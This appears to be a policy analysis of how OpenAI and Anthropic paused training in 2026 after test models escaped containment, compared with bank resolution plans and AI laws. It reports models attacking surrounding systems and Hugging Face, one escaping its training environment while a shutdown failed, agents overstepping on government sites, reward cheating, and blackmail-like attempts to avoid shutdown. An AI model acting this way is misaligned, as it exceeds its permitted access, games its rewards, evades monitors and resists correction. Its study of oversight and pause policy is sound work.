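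Employees' silence only partly explains why the tests continued, since an alert did reach people who could have stopped them. OpenAI had not yet adopted its rule that work must stop when an alert is unresolved, so the tests went on by default.

### What OpenAI stopped

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume, and quarantined the weights of the model that had done most of the damage.

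On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. That pause had already ended, but OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

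OpenAI gave more than one reason. In its announcement, it cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, its next model, might be dangerously good at hacking. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Altman told a journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", and Mowshowitz thinks this may be the main reason. If so, OpenAI was responding to misalignment as well as to weak security around its tests.

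OpenAI did not say who ordered the pause, or whether its advisers, leaders and board committee had filled the roles its framework gives them. Altman and Pachocki explained the decision publicly, which suggests that the company's top leaders made it.

The cost is also hard to establish. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the pause. Experts told Forlini's magazine, *Fortune*, that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the three months to June, so even the higher figure is about five hours' revenue. The delay may have cost far more. Writing for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) points out in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that it also came at an awkward time. Investors were disappointed that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic, which had reported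 revenue of more than $11.5 billion for the same quarter.

Before restarting its largest run, OpenAI wanted to use smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, test whether the safeguards worked and look for more evidence of alignment. It did not publish a result that would count as a pass. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold, and said that new safety and security requirements were in place. If the hold was a response to the intrusion OpenAI discovered on 19 July, it lasted less than six weeks.

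The best published evidence of improvement came from a test designed to induce models to attack the computers around them instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, attempted this in 56% of the tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Outsiders could not tell from these results whether the restarted run was safe, because the tests were simulations built around a known incident and the run was meant to produce later versions of Astra.

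### What Anthropic stopped

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests and announced on 30 July that it had found three incidents. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months.

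On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, and 17 of those actions involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. Investigators found no real-world harm.

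Anthropic disclosed its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

| Work on unreleased models | How long Anthropic stopped it | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests by outside partners | Until some time in August | Partners follow new rules on isolation and live monitoring |
| Anthropic's own hacking tests | Briefly | Stronger isolation, and a monitor that blocks attempts to escape |
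| Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, and longer for some tasks | A similar monitor; manual review or a better monitor for the rest |

Anthropic continued other training during the pause, and its staff still made heavy use of Mythos 5 and a stronger research model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used both for coding and generating data. Anthropic did not say who ordered the pause or what it cost.

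On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's pause four days later. But if Anthropic stopped its riskier training around 30 July and "several weeks" means at least three, that training was still paused on 14 August. Both can be true, because stopping certain training tasks is different from pausing a whole model, but readers in mid-August would have thought that Anthropic was carrying on as usual.

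Anthropic had also slowed down earlier in the year, before it knew of any intrusion. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat for rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, and found faults in more than 10% of them. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work.

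Those conditions make the spring effort a better example of planning than the August pause. But Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outside partners, where the July incidents occurred. Human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training tasks as false alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff had made a similar mistake in June.

METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic gave it access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. But on 1 September, the day after describing its pause, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK institute access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model,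 although similar American organisations had access. Anthropic said it was working to expand access.

### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion only the night before, and it paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August a significant number of the paused activities were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to new systems first.

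By 1 September OpenAI had decided to rate Astra Critical and announced the rating. In one expert assessment, Astra had broken out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the computer behind it. OpenAI also concluded in the announcement that its safeguards were good enough for release, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra a few days later.

OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Monitors could stop a task that looked unauthorised, and OpenAI warned that they would sometimes stop legitimate work. In a test of attempts to trick the models into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

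OpenAI took about four weeks to go from the first warning to release. That may have been enough time, because it had started preparing safeguards before the warning and had hired outside testers for some of the work. But OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and decided the remaining risk was acceptable, in the same week that its main rival launched an updated model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

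People used Astra so heavily after its release that, by 11 September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

### The failed shutdown and the September pause

OpenAI's new rule was tested on 20 September, when a research model got past the restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

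Staff therefore missed the August rule's 30-minute limit by about two hours. A drill that included a failed shutdown might have exposed the weakness beforehand, just as extra tests helped Texas power companies correct their plans. OpenAI later claimed that it could stop a model's output within 35 seconds. That ability is more useful if it also works when the automatic system fails.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Hours later it announced another pause, which covered training, evaluation and the use of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI would restart after checking its repairs and attacking the system again to look for weaknesses. It also decided to abandon the escaped model's run and begin a new one.

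*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again. Three days later, the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI's researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

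### Followed, stretched or improvised

| Decision in 2026 | What the published policy required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, July | A halt only at the Critical level, which no model had been found to reach | Improvised |
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, 7 August | A halt at the Critical level until safeguards meet the standard | Followed, before OpenAI was sure of the rating |
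| OpenAI holds its largest run until 28 August | The same, but this run was for later versions of Astra | Stretched |
| Anthropic pauses some training and tests, August | No duty to pause in these circumstances | Improvised |
| OpenAI releases Astra, early September | Safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient | Followed |
| OpenAI stops the escaped model's run, 20 September | A pause if staff cannot dismiss an alert within 30 minutes | Missed |
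| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, late September | A pause of the activity that caused the alert | Stretched |

On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that OpenAI would slow or stop unsafe development "as we have done before" and as its framework required. This simplifies the history, because the framework required the restrictions on Astra but not the pause after the attack on Hugging Face. The models that caused that harm were below Critical, the level at which OpenAI had planned to stop.

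The written trigger seems to have helped OpenAI act faster. OpenAI announced restrictions within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical. In May and June, it had no such trigger for what its staff were seeing, and the tests continued for about seven weeks after they first saw it. This is only one comparison, and by August the whole company was alert to the danger, so OpenAI might have acted quickly even without the framework.

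Improvising let OpenAI stop more than its policy required and let Anthropic keep safe training running while it repaired the risky part. But employees did not know beforehand what would stop the work, and competitors could not predict how long a pause would last. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight, said the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

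Guidelight also graded five developers on their published plans for containing an escaped model. According to ZURB, OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused some work and described the steps. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. ZURB also cites a lawyer's warning that a company that breaks a very specific promise may face a claim for deceptive marketing. This gives developers another reason to keep their plans vague, although vague plans left their staff without clear instructions in July.

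### The November report on staff fears

The argument inside the companies continued after the pauses. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the debates and said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests.

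Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said executives were out of touch with the danger, and people who knew about the models feared executives would put profit first.

The report does not establish how common these views are, because two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to speak to a journalist. But the concern did not appear to be limited to junior staff. Fortune (2026) had already quoted an AI researcher named Marks in September as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

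One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the company and sell only products or results that depend on them. This would stop customers from misusing the models, but it would do little about models that act on their own. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. An internal model can also help build its successor, so a company could stop releasing models without slowing their development.

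An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company said that its responsibility began in training, that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In their responses, neither company specified a test result that would lead it to withhold a model permanently or stop training its successor.

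### Two readings of the pauses

The summer's events partly support the view that a company can stop on its own despite competition. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while it trailed Anthropic in revenue and Anthropic was saying publicly that it did not need to pause. In September, OpenAI stopped again and gave up a training run. The US government was not forcing it to, and President Trump said that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

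A less generous reading is that the pauses were short and partial, and came after harm had occurred. Both companies kept selling their products. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after it had ended, and Anthropic announced its own after most of the training had resumed. Altman also told customers to expect new models soon, because the slowdown would affect only later releases. Some readers quoted by 刘 suspected that safety could become a respectable excuse for a training run that was going badly, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason.

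The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. OpenAI's models had broken into OpenAI itself and could read 956 stored secrets. Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was genuine, but also that more researchers would have quit if the company hadn't paused. Albergotti (2026) argues in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that customers won't keep buying unreliable products, so a company in OpenAI's position has to fix them.

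Mowshowitz accepts much of this but still gives OpenAI credit, because a company that won't stop when stopping is easy is unlikely to stop when it is hard. That seems right. The pauses are good evidence that managers can interrupt valuable training and restart it, but weaker evidence of what they would do if most of the harm fell on other people, because in July the company was one of the victims.

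A pause would be more informative evidence if it began before anyone was hurt and went against the company's commercial interest. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because the company's researchers objected before release and nobody had reported an attack by that model. However, OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny, and Altman's deputy was due at the White House the next day. Anthropic's slowdowns in February and April also came before any known harm, but a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product, so the slowdowns may have been worth it commercially.

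Records of how developers use computing power would help too. If a developer stops one large training run and uses the same chips for another, it has reordered its work more than slowed it. An outside evaluator could report how much training stopped in total, and how much computing power went to safety work instead, without revealing what the models were learning.

Before its next pause, a developer could also publish its conditions for restarting. If it then failed one of its own tests and did not restart, outsiders would know that the result had affected its decision. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether it restarted its largest run because the evidence of alignment was strong or because the engineers had finished their repairs.

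A pause would be hardest to maintain if a rival released a better model during it. For a company with a three-month lead, a two-week pause uses up about 15% of that lead and a six-week pause nearly half, assuming the company's other development stops too. A company that kept its pause while losing its lead would give much stronger evidence of its commitment than one that restarted in time. OpenAI restarted its paused run four days before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, so the launch did not test whether OpenAI would have kept waiting.

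## What happens when the law requires a failure plan

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves in the summer of 2026 what to stop and when to restart, but large banks have less freedom. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks to file a resolution plan, or living will, for winding the bank down without a public rescue. Congress passed it after the financial crisis of 2008, when governments spent heavily to rescue banks that nobody knew how to close. Regulators have graded these plans for more than a decade, and the bank failures of 2023 tested the wider planning system.

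### What a bank has to file

A bank has to start from the assumption that it has failed. It can't rely on extraordinary government support, and its board has to approve the plan. It must explain, among other things:

- how its parent company would go through bankruptcy, and what would happen to each important subsidiary;
- how much cash and capital the subsidiaries would need, and where they would get it;
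- how payments and other services that the economy depends on would continue;
- who would take the decisions, and which contracts, computer systems or legal obstacles could get in the way.

Part of the plan is public. The rest goes only to the Federal Reserve, which supervises the parent companies, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks.

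If both agencies find a plan "not credible", or find that it would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, the bank has to correct it, normally within 90 days. If it doesn't, they can jointly impose stricter capital or liquidity requirements, or limit its growth and activities. After two more years, they can order it to sell parts of its business. Unlike the Alaskan officials who dealt with Alyeska, bank regulators have several penalties they could realistically use.

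### How the regulators graded the plans

The first plans arrived in 2012, and the early grades were poor.

| Review announced | Plans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 11 | The FDIC found all 11 not credible; the Federal Reserve demanded improvements but did not join that finding |
| April 2016 | 8 | Both agencies found 5 not credible; one agency alone rejected 2 more; neither rejected the last |
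| December 2016 | 5, resubmitted | 4 banks had corrected their plans; Wells Fargo had not |
| June 2024 | 8 | Weaknesses in 4, with no joint finding that a plan was not credible |

In 2014, the agencies criticized the banks for unrealistic assumptions about how customers, trading partners and investors would behave. The oil companies had made a similar mistake by assuming good weather and perfect cooperation. But because the Federal Reserve did not join the FDIC's finding, the banks faced no legal penalty and were only told to improve their plans.

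The joint finding in 2016 had more force. It required Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo to correct their plans by October or risk penalties. Four of them did. Wells Fargo left two of its three deficiencies unresolved, so the agencies barred it from setting up international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after it corrected the plan.

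In the reviews from 2017 to 2024, the agencies did not jointly reject another plan from the eight largest American banks. Part of the reason is that the banks simplified their legal structures, issued long-term debt that could absorb losses, and placed cash where failing subsidiaries would need it. But they had also learned what the examiners wanted, and the grades alone do not show how much each factor contributed.

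In the 2024 review, the agencies checked the banks' plans and also tested whether the banks could unwind their derivatives, financial contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. When the agencies changed the conditions from those in a bank's own plan, they found weaknesses at Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. The FDIC judged Citigroup's problem more serious than the Federal Reserve did, so again the agencies made no joint finding. A bank that chooses its own test conditions can pass for years, as Alyeska could when it prepared for its own drills.

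None of the eight banks has since gone through the bankruptcy it planned for. The two failures that say most about planning happened elsewhere.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Its parent company did not have to file a resolution plan, because Congress and the regulators had relaxed the rules for banks of its size in 2018 and 2019. The bank had to file a separate plan with the FDIC, and first did so in December 2022. It failed on 10 March 2023, which left the FDIC little time to review the plan and the bank almost none to correct it.

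During the run, customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so the customers who held them risked losing money if they waited.

The FDIC failed to sell the bank over the weekend. On 12 March, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced an exception to the usual rules that let the FDIC protect all depositors, including the uninsured. The Federal Reserve also created a new lending programme for other banks. The FDIC then ran Silicon Valley Bank through a temporary "bridge bank" and sold most of it to First Citizens about two weeks later.

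The Federal Reserve's review, published that April under its vice-chair Michael Barr, mainly blamed the bank's managers and directors. It also criticised supervisors for not understanding how vulnerable the bank was and for being too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. The bank had failed its own tests of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis, and its managers had responded partly by adopting easier assumptions. It had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending window, and it lacked some of the arrangements for doing so quickly. This was a failure of rehearsal and resources more than of resolution planning, because the bank might have gained time if it had been able to borrow on 9 March.

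In 2024 the FDIC required banks with at least $100 billion in assets to plan for a failure in which nobody buys them over the first weekend. In April 2025, under new leadership, the agency waived several of the planning requirements so that banks could focus on information that would help it find a buyer. The people in charge can therefore relax a legal duty to plan once the last failure seems distant, just as they can relax a voluntary commitment.

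### Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank's plan was new, but Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had filed failure plans in the United States since 2012. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had also prepared a strategy for the whole group. Under that strategy, FINMA would have turned tens of billions of francs of the bank's bonds into new shares, so that investors rather than taxpayers paid to restore it.

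When customers lost confidence in Credit Suisse in March 2023, the authorities had this option ready but instead arranged for UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion francs. The government used emergency powers to support the sale. It guaranteed part of the central bank's lending and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses. FINMA also wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds.

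Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, told the newspaper NZZ soon afterwards that following the plan to the letter would have caused considerable economic damage, and that this was no time for experiments. No country had put such a large international bank through the process. Authorities find it hardest to choose an untested plan when a lot depends on the outcome. The first to try one also bears most of the risk, while others learn from the result.

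Official reviews judged the plan more favourably. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, concluded in October 2023 that resolution had been a workable alternative, but it also found gaps, including legal difficulties with converting bonds held by American investors. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that the bank's own leaders were mainly responsible for its collapse. It also criticised the government for being slow to create a public source of emergency cash for a large bank in resolution, without which the plan would have been much harder to carry out.

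The authorities improvised in both failures, so resolution plans could be read as fantasy documents. But the plan for Credit Suisse gave the Swiss government a second option, which probably helped it negotiate with UBS. Nobody can know whether the plan would have worked, but the case shows that having an approved plan doesn't commit anyone to using it.

Credit Suisse also met its capital requirements throughout the crisis. Its main capital ratio was about 14% at the end of 2022, far above the level that would automatically have triggered losses for bondholders. Customers left because they no longer trusted the bank, a danger that the ratio, though precise, did not measure. OpenAI's Critical thresholds have a similar problem because they measure ability and not alignment.

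### What AI laws ask developers to write down

AI law follows some of this approach but requires less. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, who is responsible inside the company, how it protects model weights, and how it identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents". It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally.

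These incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Such deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to produce it. This narrow definition might exclude the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack injured nobody and began during a test.

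New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act originally went further than California's SB 53, but the legislature agreed to bring it closer to that law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state will supervise developers through a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

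The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply to every developer that sells such models in the EU.

| | US bank resolution plans | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
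|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the document says about failure | How to close the bank, with what cash and on whose decision | How the developer finds and responds to critical incidents | Much the same as California | How it responds to serious incidents, and when it will not go ahead with a model |
| Outside review | Two agencies, which can jointly reject the plan | None required | A state office, which does not approve plans in advance | Outside evaluators in most cases; supervision by the EU's AI Office |
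| Rehearsal | Agencies test some of the bank's abilities | None required | None required | No required drill of a halt |
| First incident report | Separate rules | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | Limits on growth, then forced sales | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
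| In force | Since 2012 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The EU Code comes closest to the bank rules. A signatory has to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and restrict, withdraw or hold back any model that exceeds it. It also has to give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power. But this plan covers one dangerous model, and none of the three regimes requires a company to explain how it would pay its staff, look after its customers or secure its models if its whole approach to alignment failed.

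The reporting deadlines are the strongest part of the state laws because they are simple to check. But New York's 72-hour deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, so it gives companies no reason to look harder for one. It would not have revealed Anthropic's earliest intrusion any sooner, because the company had not noticed it.

The fines vary enormously in size. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the three months to September was almost $17 billion. At that rate, the company takes in California's maximum fine for one violation about every eight minutes. A fine of three per cent of a year's revenue at the same rate would be about $2 billion, which is large enough to matter to its directors. Even that is probably a weaker threat than the one Wells Fargo faced, because the agencies could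 stop the bank from growing until it produced a better plan.

SB 53 gives developers another legal reason to keep their plans vague, because it makes them keep the promises they publish but largely lets them decide how precise those promises are. The bank regulators avoid this problem by rejecting vague plans. A state that wanted usable plans from AI developers would need the power to do the same, and staff who understood the models well enough to use it.

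### Why developers may prepare too little together

Even if every company had a good plan, there would still be a gap if the plans didn't fit together, which was a weakness of the separate plans for Prince William Sound. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would respond together if prevention failed.

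Mengesha's case holds even if safeguards are good. If they stop 99% of dangerous incidents, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is about 40%. Some failures also cross the categories that companies use. For example, a model might copy itself out of a developer's computers but be unable to improve itself, and the developer, the cloud provider and the government might each think that someone else should act. A developer's separate policies for hacking and biology might also not cover a cyberattack that disables the safety procedures at a biological laboratory.

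Mengesha expects companies to invest too little in dealing with such cases, for several reasons:

- **Costs and benefits fall on different people.** A developer that slows its work or keeps an emergency team on standby pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Each company can wait for others to pay.
- **Vagueness is useful.** Managers who publish a precise trigger lose room to bargain with regulators and respond to rivals.
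- **Triggers can be wrong.** False alarms make people lose faith in them and push for looser standards, while missed alarms let harm build up.
- **Upkeep is expensive.** Without continuing money and skilled staff, live monitoring decays into an occasional check.

Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which players could avoid a shared disaster by together contributing enough money. When they did not know where the threshold for disaster was, they contributed too little, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Similarly, AI developers disagree about which level of ability is dangerous and do not know what their rivals would do if they reached it. The experiments are only a model of that situation, and a few large companies that meet regularly may find it easier to cooperate than strangers in a laboratory.

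The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a response stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and contradictions in these responses, and exercises would test the plans. Anyone could read the scenarios, but the responses could stay confidential.

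This is close to the five-part test, but the registry is a useful addition. A bank's resolution plan mainly concerns that bank, whereas the registry would show whether two organisations were both counting on the same cloud provider, or each expecting the other to issue the public warning. Mengesha points to similar arrangements in other fields. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of certain health emergencies within a set time, and nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents so that they don't have to agree on terms during one.

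To discourage empty promises, companies could post a bond that they would lose if their own trigger occurred and they failed to act. If a pause would cost a developer $2 billion and there were a 50% chance that anyone could prove it had ignored its trigger, the bond would have to exceed $4 billion to make pausing the cheaper choice. If better monitoring raised the chance of proof to 90%, about $2.2 billion would be enough. Companies with good plans could also get lighter regulation or access to government contracts.

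Mengesha concedes that companies could file impressive responses they don't intend to carry out, that officials could mistake a full registry for readiness, and that companies or agencies could capture the panel. The first two worries are realistic, given the record of bank plans. That record also casts doubt on the suggestion that transparency may be enough without legal force, because the banks improved most visibly after the agencies threatened penalties. But Mengesha's argument for starting with willing participants is persuasive, because a worldwide agreement may take years, while a few developers and one government could begin by comparing their plans for a single scenario.

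### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the American public to describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. This reverses the incentive that kept TEPCO silent, because a company preparing to sell shares protects itself by disclosing as many risks as its lawyers can identify.

Anthropic (2026) sent regulators a confidential draft of its IPO filing in June and made the filing public on 26 October. The filing has 335 pages, nearly a third of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that long lists of risks are common,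 so length alone is little evidence of candour.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that misaligned systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also warns that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to correct it or introduce flaws into later models. Models are getting better at hiding their objectives, and the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". If a catastrophe happened, the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage.

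The second and third warnings are directly relevant to Google DeepMind's eight conditions, because a developer that uses AI for alignment research needs to know whether that AI is aligned. They also describe how a trigger could fail. If measurement gets worse as models get more capable, the evidence for a halt may weaken as the need for one grows.

Anthropic also treats competition as a risk, telling investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Mills reports that the company admits abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. Anthropic also says some of its models have shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to avoid being shut down.

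The closest warning about slowing down concerns regulation. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reproduces passages in which Anthropic says that rules it supports could "affect how and when we develop or release new models" and slow its growth relative to competitors. Anthropic adds that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less open companies. Because admitting risk can lead directly to closer scrutiny, companies have another reason to reveal only what the law requires.

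These warnings describe what could go wrong and how it could hurt shareholders. They do not set a level of misalignment at which Anthropic would stop, or explain what it would do if it fell permanently behind. Securities law does not require this, since investors need to know the risks but can price the shares without seeing the plans for handling them. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to accept real costs for safety in the filing, to sound more like a normal company.

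Forced disclosure did reveal information that Anthropic had not published voluntarily. The company amended its filing to say that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its safety policy page. The amendment also removed an earlier sentence saying that no current model had exceeded the threshold. A company selling shares has to correct its filing when something important changes, whereas Anthropic's own policy allows months between risk reports.

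OpenAI was preparing its own share sale in September. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how both companies' lawyers would describe the risk of ending civilisation. If OpenAI's filing has to cover the same dangers, investors will be able to compare the two companies' descriptions of them, which is difficult to do using their safety frameworks.

The financial pages of Anthropic's filing may be more useful than the risk factors for judging a halt, because they allow a rough estimate of what it would cost. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion. Based on Rijo's figures, its operating costs from July to September were about $15.5 billion, excluding $2 billion in non-cash costs. If those costs stayed the same, the cash would last about two years with no revenue, or more than four and a half years if sales halved.

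| | Quarterly revenue | Quarterly shortfall | How long $131 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales continue as before | $17.0 billion | None | Indefinitely |
| Sales halve | $8.5 billion | $7.0 billion | 4.7 years |
| Sales stop | None | $15.5 billion | 2.1 years |

On these numbers, Anthropic could afford a pause of several months today. But its costs will rise, because it has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its cash would cover about 15% of that. Mills notes that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could put the company in default on others and force it to repay debt early.

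Each new contract for computing power makes a long halt in training more expensive. Anthropic could reduce that cost by negotiating the right to delay payments or resell the computing power if it stopped training for safety reasons. A bank regulator would expect a resolution plan to include such terms and an estimate of the cash the company would need on the day it decided to stop.
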